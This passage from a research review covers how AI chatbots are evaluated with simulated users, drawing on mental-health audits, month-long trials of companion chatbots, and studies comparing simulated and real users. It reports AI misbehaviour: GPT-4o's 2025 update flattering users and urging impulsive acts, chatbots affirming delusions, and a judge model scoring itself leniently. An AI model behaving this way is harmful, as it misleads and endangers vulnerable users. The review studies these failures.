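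In Shen and colleagues' study, a judge model scores each day from 0 (actively harmful) to 4 (safe and helpful). When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks for an earlier reply that may have started the trouble, and the program takes a point off the days the judge identifies. For example, if a chatbot went along with a child's hostile remark on day 2 and the conversation turned harmful on day 5, day 2 could lose a point. This can reveal a slow failure that looked harmless at first, but the link between the two days is the judge's opinion. To test it, the researchers would have to change the day 2 reply and rerun the later days.

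### Whether chatbots get worse over the simulated period

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated conversations, concerning behaviour generally increased from turn to turn, most steeply with users in psychotic or manic states. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated early or gradually, and others deteriorated and then recovered. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed many failures. But the simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, so the trend combines the effects of conversation length and sustained pressure.

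*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, together with the reviewers' reports. One reviewer pointed out that ten turns are very few compared with the thousands of messages that people in recent tragedies had exchanged. The reviewer also objected to how the researchers treated conversations that ended early. The simulated user could stop once it had achieved its aim, and the analysis then repeated the last score up to turn 10. Repeating the score would hide any recovery the chatbot would have made after a bad reply.

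The researchers continued these conversations to turn 10. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by only 0.23 points on a 10-point scale, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same overall pattern. These results answer the objection about early stopping fairly well, but they don't extend beyond ten turns, a cap the published paper lists as a limitation.

Another objection was that the researchers had accessed the chatbots through a programming interface, which lacked the memory and personalisation of the consumer apps. Juneja and Lomidze avoided this problem by using an automated browser to operate the real Replika app.

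Shen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about time, that short tests overestimate safety, but their main evidence for it is weak. They plot the share of runs whose average score so far is at least as high as their score on day 1. This share is 100% on day 1 by definition, and by day 30 it had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model.

The share of runs that keep up their day-1 safety level would fall even if the chatbot never changed. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance each day of scoring 4 on safety and otherwise scores 2. In 70% of runs, the day-1 score will be 4, and practically all of those runs will average below 4 by day 30. Only the 30% that started with a 2 will have kept up their day-1 level, although the chatbot was equally safe throughout.

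The study also finds that a stable estimate takes about 20 simulated days, or 140 turns. This may be partly arithmetic as well. By day 20, each new day makes up only a twentieth of the average, so the curve tends to flatten whatever the chatbot does. More days still give a better estimate of a chatbot's typical behaviour. To show that the chatbot got worse over time, the researchers could shuffle the days in each run and check whether the curve falls more steeply in the real order than in the shuffled ones.

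Shen and colleagues report that delayed risk was greatest for adolescents, but they simulated adolescents with Llama 4 Maverick, children aged 7 to 13 with Qwen-Max, and the youngest children and young adults with GPT-4o. The differences between age groups could therefore come from the models as well as from the ages.

The average scores don't depend on the order of the days, so they are more informative. The six models did worst on encouraging independence in young adults, averaging about 1.9 out of 4, and did fairly well on explicit dangers such as sharing sensitive data. When adolescents tested the limits of intimacy with a chatbot, all six models responded less safely to the moderately vulnerable persona than to the highly vulnerable one. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs do not. Developers who test only on users in open crisis could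 miss these less safe responses.

In all of these results, Shen and colleagues observed how models answered a simulated young person. Their own program generated the simulated user's growing attachment or anxiety, so those changes aren't evidence that the chatbot would have this effect on a child.

### Whether the two sides form a loop

Weilnhammer and colleagues proposed that much of the harm comes from what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. In one example, a user believes the neighbours are watching them, and the chatbot agrees. The user feels understood and shares more elaborate suspicions, the chatbot agrees again, and the belief grows stronger. A response that would comfort most people makes this person worse because of how their illness works.

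A reviewer objected that rising scores don't prove there is a loop. A chatbot that kept getting worse whatever the user did would produce the same scores. The reviewer suggested changing a message partway through and seeing what happened next.

The researchers edited simulated conversations and reran them from the point of the edit, which no study of real people can do. They found 518 conversations that had continued after the chatbot scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the chatbot reply again. The new replies were much less concerning. In another, they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was 0.68 points less concerning than in the original version, and the difference was still 0.42 points four turns later.

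These experiments show that a chatbot responds to what the user has just written, and that one safer reply can improve the replies that follow. They provide much weaker evidence that the user responds to the chatbot, which a feedback loop also requires. After a safer reply, the simulated users pushed only slightly less hard. The researchers found this difficult to interpret because the simulated users were still instructed to pursue their aims, and they wrote that a conclusive test would need more realistic simulated users. The claim that a real person's delusion hardens in response to the chatbot is therefore based on clinical knowledge, not on the 810 conversations.

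The first experiment also suggests that failure rates from such a study depend heavily on how insistent the simulated user is. A developer can still use these rates to compare two chatbots if the simulated users are equally insistent with both.

### Checks by human experts

Reviewers also wanted more human validation, since a single psychiatrist had checked the original scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports 491 ratings of 375 exchanges by 27 doctors. They rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at 4.14 out of 5 on average, and 80% of the ratings were "broadly plausible" or better. But the doctors knew that a language model had written the user's side. They also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a person would behave as the simulated user did over ten turns.

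The doctors' safety ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.49. Ratings from pairs of doctors who rated the same exchange correlated slightly less, at 0.41. The judge model therefore ranked replies about as reliably as one doctor would, though doctors evidently disagree a good deal about how harmful a single reply is.

The ratings also depend on the judge. When the researchers used four of the tested chatbots as judges, a chatbot rated its own conversations 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than the other three did. The main results avoid this problem because their judges were not among the tested chatbots.

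Shen and colleagues had three experts in psychology, education and AI safety rescore 100 episodes without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement was substantial, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 exchanges by hand, and their judge model agreed on 86.8% of them. Only about 15% of Replika's replies were harmful, so if the same was true of the 250, a judge that called every reply harmless would have done almost as well, agreeing on about 85%.

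All of these experts assessed personas, single messages or the chatbot's replies. None of the four studies compared its simulated users with real users of the same chatbots, or checked whether people change as its personas did. The most direct check would be to expose real people to the same conversations, but for young children and people in crisis this would be unethical, which is why researchers used simulation. Researchers could instead compare simulated conversations with records of past harm, such as the logs from 19 people that Moore and colleagues analysed.

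## The case that effects on people need real people and real time

In a long rollout with a simulated user, a language model predicts how the user would react. For some failures this hardly matters, because a judge model can recognise a harmful reply whether a person or a model prompted it. But dependence, lost skill and altered belief are changes in a person, and a simulation can only predict them.

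Sceptics argue that a simulation can't supply an observation nobody has made. A simulated user's reactions depend on its training data and instructions. People wrote most of that data before the new product existed, and the part about chatbots describes older ones. If a new model makes people dependent in a way that older models did not, the data contains no example of it. The simulator may still predict this correctly, but its output doesn't show whether it has.

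More computing power doesn't help. Let δ be the real effect of a month's use, and suppose the simulator is wrong by an average of *b*. The average of *n* simulated months is then

δ + *b* ± σ/√*n*

where σ is the spread between one simulated month and another. A developer can make the last term tiny by running the simulation overnight, but *b* stays the same size, and only measurements on people can reveal it. Hardware engineers have an advantage here, because the component in their oven is the product itself and it really corrodes. A simulated user is a model of a person, so running it faster only produces the predictions sooner.

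A developer would have to study people to find out whether they react to a new chatbot much as they did to the last one. If they do, a prediction from old records would be good enough. How long the study has to last depends on how well people's first reactions predict their later ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

First reactions can be misleading, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

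OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

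The episode supports the sceptics less than OpenAI's explanation suggests. The fault surfaced within days of release in a product with 500 million weekly users, so finding it took many users but not months of use. Flattery is also visible in a single reply, so a judge model told to look for it might well have caught it before launch. OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

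The small trial shows that testing with real people is not enough if the test is short. Users approved of the model because people rate a reply by how it feels at the time. OpenAI would have had to leave the update in place to learn what months of such flattery do to someone.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's first impressions of an AI differ from their impressions after a month. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less "relationship-seeking". The model ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and at the warm extreme it claimed to have feelings. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings of the vector. Participants talked to the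 model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen, each by a little under 0.2 points a session. A developer who compared the two after one conversation would have overestimated the long-run advantage almost threefold.

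Attachment, by contrast, increased, as measured by participants' weekly ratings of how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while the sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. The rise came mainly in the final week, so part of it may simply reflect that people were about to lose access. But everyone was losing access, and those with relationship-seeking versions were still about 6 points more distressed over the month as a whole.

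Individual participants changed in very different ways. The researchers classed 23% of them as coming to want the AI more but like it less, and 45% as coming to both want and like it more. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would fall into the first group. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one in every 11.

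A companion experiment measured the effects of a single session on another 1,506 people, who talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. After four weeks of sessions, the relationship-seeking versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9. A month after one session, the corresponding differences were 1.3 and 0.9, too small to distinguish from zero. After the full month, 44% of people also chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had one session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the two experiments, so the goodbye comparison is weaker than the others.

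The trial also suggests that the change came from the participants. Half of them used a version of the model with notes on their earlier sessions, and half used one that started afresh each time. The notes made no detectable difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model. A chatbot with no memory is the same on day 20 as on day 1, so if its appeal changes, the people must have changed, or at least what they chose to talk about. A simulated rollout that carries only text from one session to the next contains nothing that would produce this change.

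Within the first week, people came to see the relationship-seeking versions as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points, and this view then held steady. Ratings of helpfulness barely changed. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health even after four weeks, although people who discussed emotional topics ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

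The design can't separate elapsed time from amount of use, so it doesn't show that the other effects need weeks. The four-week group had 21 sessions and the comparison group had one. At 10 minutes each, 21 sessions take three and a half hours, which a volunteer could complete in an afternoon. To test whether that would have the same effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to complete the same sessions in a day or over a month. None of the trials in this section included this comparison, so the evidence that effects on people need real people to study is much better than the evidence that they need real time.

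### Whether the first week predicts the fourth

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found more stability. In this trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

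Participants first rated their emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, and this score strongly predicted their final one, with a regression coefficient (β) of 0.76. The coefficient for problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences, was 0.72. A one-week study can therefore give a good indication of who will be most dependent after four weeks.

The first-week dependence score helps predict the fourth-week score, but it is much less useful for working out what the chatbot does to people. If everyone's dependence rose by a point between the first week and the fourth, the first score would predict the last one just as well. Dependence was not measured before the first conversation, so any that formed in the first week counts as part of the starting level. The average after that week was low, at 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5.

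People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier (β = 0.03), more dependent on it (0.10) and socialising less with other people (−0.05), after adjustment for their earlier scores. This is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues had no comparison group and can't rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

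Voice had a small advantage over text at average levels of use. Users of the engaging voice, for instance, were less dependent than text users (β = −0.11). The advantage shrank or disappeared among people who talked longer each day, so a trial with only light users would have made voice look safer than it is for heavy users.

An early trend can also point the wrong way. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.ai and had them talk once a week to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each week the participants rated it on 22 measures, and the researchers compared the results with how the same people had rated their own companions. These are some of the gaps, where a positive number means that people rated their own companion higher:

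| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Results from only the first two weeks would have suggested that people were losing interest in the new chatbot, but most of the gaps had closed again by the fourth week. The first week's ratings were a better guide to the fourth week's than the second week's were. Hwang and colleagues attribute the good first impression to carry-over, in which people transfer their feelings about their own companion to a new one.

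Some of the recovery could be due to people dropping out. Only 84 of the 110 remained by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The researchers also fitted curves to the weekly gaps and predicted that most would close completely after five to eight sessions. That prediction extrapolates from very few points and has the same weakness as the hardware forecasts that relied on the shape of a curve.

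A trial can also end before the effect of stopping use appears. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 users of role-play companions in Australia through seven days of use and seven days without it. Mood tended to improve within each day's session, but among 12 people with high social anxiety, daily mood fell between the first day and the sixth. Each session could therefore seem to help them even as their mood declined over the week.

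Depression scores fell during the week of use in the two groups with the most distress, then rose again in one of them after people stopped. If this rebound is real, a study that ended on day 7 would have shown only a benefit. But the group had ten members, and the published statistics are inconsistent, since a test statistic of *Z* = 1.05 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.29, not the 0.040 that Deng and colleagues give. The earlier fall is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people who score high on a questionnaire often score lower the next time.

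Benefits can also take weeks to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish. The two groups started at similar levels of positive emotion, but app users were ahead by 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6. A one-week test would probably have missed this benefit.

Across these studies, early measurements are fairly good at identifying which people will score highest later, and at capturing simple judgements such as whether a chatbot is helpful. They are poor at forecasting how an average will change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) offers one possible reason. In this survey, heavier use at the start had no direct link with later well-being, and predicted slightly lower well-being only through continued use. The links were weak (between −0.02 and −0.03) and the study can't establish cause, but if the pattern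 holds, a tester would need to know who will still be using the product later.

### What a month leaves out

Most of this evidence covers only about a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which tested Replika, notes that earlier studies of this kind lasted three to five weeks, and mentions only one with a control group. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short to capture longer-term effects or the ways people adapt. None of these trials measured whether people lost a skill, such as writing or making decisions unaided, and that loss could easily take longer than a month.

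Participants in the GPT-4o trial also talked to it for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes. Allan Brooks, whose month-long delusion ChatGPT encouraged, averaged about 14 hours a day. A trial of such light use therefore provides little evidence about what happened to him, and ethics rules would make it hard to run one at his level of use.

A human trial of this size also cannot rule out rare harms. If none of the 1,996 people who began the month of sessions with the steered Llama model had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 665 by the 3/*n* rule. Among 500 million weekly users, that would be about 750,000 people. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a trial would need three million volunteers.

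The pace of releases is another problem. Fang and colleagues published their results on GPT-4o in March 2025, and a month later OpenAI changed that model's personality, then reversed the change. Kirk's team partly avoided this problem by varying a kind of behaviour that many models share, so their results may still be useful after people stop using Llama 3.1.

### Why people won't volunteer for the worst cases

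Few people would agree to spend a month using a chatbot that might make them delusional, and an ethics committee would be right to reject such a study. Informed consent also weakens the test, because someone who has just read that a chatbot may encourage false beliefs is on guard in a way that Brooks was not.

The trials that did go ahead had to protect their participants, and the protections limit what the results can show. Deng's team excluded people with serious mental health conditions or in psychiatric treatment, who are among the people most at risk. Kirk's team gave everyone a button to end a session and report harm, held weekly debriefings and explained the study at length at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. These responsible precautions probably made serious harm less likely than in ordinary use.

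Researchers have turned to synthetic patients and synthetic children for this reason, but the sceptical argument applies most strongly to them, because records of people in such a state are scarce.

### Steinhardt's division of the work

In May 2026 Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, proposed using each method for what it does best. Posting as jsteinhardt, he separated the question of how strongly an AI system tends to show a behaviour, such as flattery, from the question of what that behaviour does to people.

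Researchers would use short simulations to find out how the model behaves. The simulated users need to resemble people only closely enough to draw out the same behaviour from the model, and they don't have to change as people do over months. Researchers would use psychological research, long-term human studies and expert judgement to work out how that behaviour affects people. Further human studies would then check whether the combined findings predict those effects correctly.

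In symbols, if *r*(*b*) is how often a model shows behaviour *b*, and *e*(*b*) is the harm each instance does, then

expected harm = Σ *r*(*b*) *e*(*b*)

This approach is attractive because *e* is a property of people and *r* is a property of the model. A developer who releases a new model every two months could use the same *e* for years and would only have to remeasure *r* for each release, which takes days. Steinhardt adds that simulations allow fair comparisons between models and don't require a large user base, so they are especially useful to outside evaluators. He responds to the worry that a company could use such simulations to learn how to manipulate people by saying that it could already do this by experimenting on its own users.

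Kirk's team has in effect tried the first two steps. Their trial measured the effects of relationship-seeking on people. They also had a judge model score 100 AI models from 2023 to 2025 on 100 prompts, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering setting of 0.28, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version. Attachment peaked at 0.5, so by this measure ordinary chatbots are moving towards the level at which people become most attached.

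The same results show that multiplying a rate by a fixed harm is too simple. The model was much more relationship-seeking at a setting of 1 than at 0.5, but people became less attached to it. A tester who counted warm replies and assumed that more were worse would have ranked these two versions in the wrong order. Harm has to be modelled as a curve, which requires human data at several points along it. The researchers also didn't take the third step, which would have been to have people use the 100 models for a month and see whether the predicted attachment appeared.

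On long-term effects, Steinhardt cites a study of Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Afterwards they placed a lower value on Facebook and continued to use it much less, so their earlier valuation was a poor guide to how they would feel without it.

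This design avoids much of the consent problem, because it asks people to stop something they already do. It can also pick up effects of years of use that no four-week trial could create. However, it measures what happens when people quit, which need not be the reverse of what happened when they started. A person who has lost a skill may not regain it in four weeks. The design also requires a product that people already use, so it can't replace a forecast made before release, only check it afterward.

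The proposal has a more serious problem if the model behaves differently with people whom long use has changed. Suppose a chatbot endorses a false belief in 2% of its replies to ordinary users and in 30% of its replies to users who are already convinced of it. Short simulations with ordinary users would give a rate of 2%. If 5% of real users become convinced over a few months and everyone writes equally often, the overall rate is 3.4%. The simulated estimate is then only 1.4 percentage points too low overall, but it is too low by a factor of 15 for the people most at risk.

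When Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote a simulated patient's message to be calmer, the chatbots' replies became much less concerning, so a model's behaviour depends heavily on the state of the person writing to it. That state also appears to shift with use. In the first week of the month-long trial, people who discussed emotional topics felt 4 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people who discussed politics. In the fourth week, the difference was 9 points. A simulated user modelled on someone's first week would hold back things that person would later disclose.

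Testers could run short simulations that start from later states, with simulated users who already trust the chatbot, depend on it or hold a delusion that its replies support. This would correct the estimate of *r* for each kind of user. But testers would need records of people who had reached those states to build the simulated users, and they would need to know how many people reach each state to weight the results. Both kinds of data have to come from long human studies or logs of real use. For a new kind of product, neither would exist until some people had already used it for months.

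## How closely simulated users match people within one conversation

Steinhardt's proposal works only if a chatbot behaves the same way with simulated users as it would with people. Researchers had doubts about this before anyone used large language models to simulate users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, reported that dialogue systems tuned to one simulated user often worked badly with another, or with people, and called this the method's major limitation. Since 2025, several teams have measured how closely language models match people by giving both the same tasks.

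### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. Normally a language model plays the customer from a short description of what the customer wants, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people from the United States play the customer instead. Three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks.

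To score the simulators, the researchers built a likeness index that runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 compare how customers behave. Each is an average of simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a simulator's figure is *M* and the human figure is *H*, the score for that count is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

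For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 7.

ECE (expected calibration error) compares outcomes instead of wording. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, measured the gap in each band between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, and averaged the gaps. Eval compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent in a survey after the conversation.

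| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: length, politeness and style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| D2: how much information, how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| D3: questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| D4: frustration, blame, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE): agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
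| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31. Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of its distance from the human score.

The single number can mislead, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the least lifelike simulated customers, yet the agent's success rates with it matched those with people as closely as two groups of people matched each other. An unrealistic customer can evidently produce a realistic success rate, perhaps because some of its errors cancel out. The index also compares averages, so a simulator whose customers were all mildly annoyed could match a population in which most people were calm and a few were furious. That simulator would leave out the furious customers a developer needs in order to find rare failures.

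### Why polite customers make an agent look better

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the users were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one.

Some of the conversations suggest why. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway.

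A simulated customer who volunteers every detail doesn't test whether the agent asks for what it needs, and one who goes along with a mistake doesn't test whether the agent can recover from it. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They didn't vary politeness, completeness and patience separately, so the study doesn't show how much each adds to the agent's success.

The measure of success is also crude. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The program scored conversations with people and simulators in the same way, so the two success rates can still be compared, but neither is a good estimate of how often customers got what they wanted.

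The study may understate the gap between simulated users and real ones because of how it filtered the human conversations. The human participants were also playing a part, and the researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which someone had played it badly. Some of the discarded participants were probably careless or confused, as some real customers are. When the researchers checked the filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that one researcher would have kept.

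Language models also rated the agent more favorably than participants did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than participants' by about 55% of the scale's length, although its ratings of task completion were slightly lower. A developer who asks a simulated user whether it was satisfied should expect an overly positive answer.

### Whom the simulators represent worst

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. They ran the same agent, GPT-4o, on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by 3 or 4 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.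 The newer model may also have seen the benchmark in training. Either way, a company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in its product.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. In the United States they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

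| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American groups was larger and remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded at 52.1% of tasks for Standard speakers and 33.4% for the other group, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulated rate of 50% was therefore about right for Standard speakers but far too optimistic for the other group.

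Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulator, because they graded each task by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five. The task would then be graded 0%, and the agent would tend to do better than that in any repeat, with people or a simulator. The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem, because the researchers compared every group's results with the same grades.

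The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones. The user alone was at fault in 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of the human ones, typically through ambiguity, misunderstanding or following only part of the instructions. This may be the most useful result for anyone using simulation to find faults. Engineers working from the simulated failures would spend their time on the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear requests, although unclear requests were the more common problem with people.

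### Search, writing and tutoring

Both of these studies used one benchmark and had people act out someone else's request. Studies of other tasks find much the same bias.

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied conversational search, where a person looks for information over several turns. A language model prompted to simulate the user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the human-written conversations. A classifier trained to tell the two apart had an AUC of 0.88, which means that, given one message of each kind, it would rate the simulated one as more likely to be simulated 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

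*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations across 16 domains, from travel planning to mental health. The simulated users were more easily satisfied and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback. They also disclosed more about themselves and usually made fewer writing mistakes. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102.

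In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both what simulators leave out of real users' behaviour and what they add to it. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations, and in the versions produced by 24 simulators. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how many real and simulated conversations fell into each. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages and flat orders that real users send, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that they seldom include. Its distance from real users was 0.246, the smallest of any simulator on coding, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users. On writing tasks, every simulator was further from real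 users.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, either for maths tutoring or to write a document, and then rated the assistant. GPT-4o replayed the user's part, and another model rated the assistant in the simulated conversations. With a simple prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents, where 1 would mean the same order. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of the user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

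A correlation of this size would be useful, but a developer may not be able to reproduce it. Dou and colleagues drew each profile from a conversation, then had the simulation predict that same conversation's rating. If a student struggled because the tutor was poor, the profile would describe a struggling student, and a simulated student who followed it would probably struggle too. Nobody has such a conversation for an unreleased model. The correlations also measure how well the order of the ratings matches, so they would be just as high if every simulated rating were two points too high.

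### Asking a model to be more difficult

The easiest remedy is to prompt the simulator to avoid its unrealistic behavior. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, using a persona prompt to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of the customer's messages or words | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
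|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The simulated customer became less polite but far too uncertain, and showed less emotion even though it was instructed to show more. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

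Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, acting as the simulated user, to use fewer polite words. Its results moved closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. Giving the simulated user a local name and city improved the match for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria and worsened the match for Kenya.

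More detailed personas can also make simulated users less like real ones. Liu and colleagues gave three models either a generic persona ("a human user") or one written for the situation, such as an adult with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. With the specific persona, all three wrote more (GPT-5.2's average rose from 659 to 2,102 words per conversation) and differed more from real users in what they revealed about themselves. Models apparently tend to recite the biographical details they are given, which a real person with diabetes mostly leaves out when asking a question.

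In *AutoSim*, a classifier was used to tell simulated messages from real ones, and no prompt lowered its AUC much below about 0.85. When the model was told to write about 12 words and skip the pleasantries, its averages mostly matched those of real messages, but the classifier could still tell the messages apart. Showing the model examples of real messages brought the average length to 12.3 words, but the simulated messages were just as easy to detect.

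### Training on what people write

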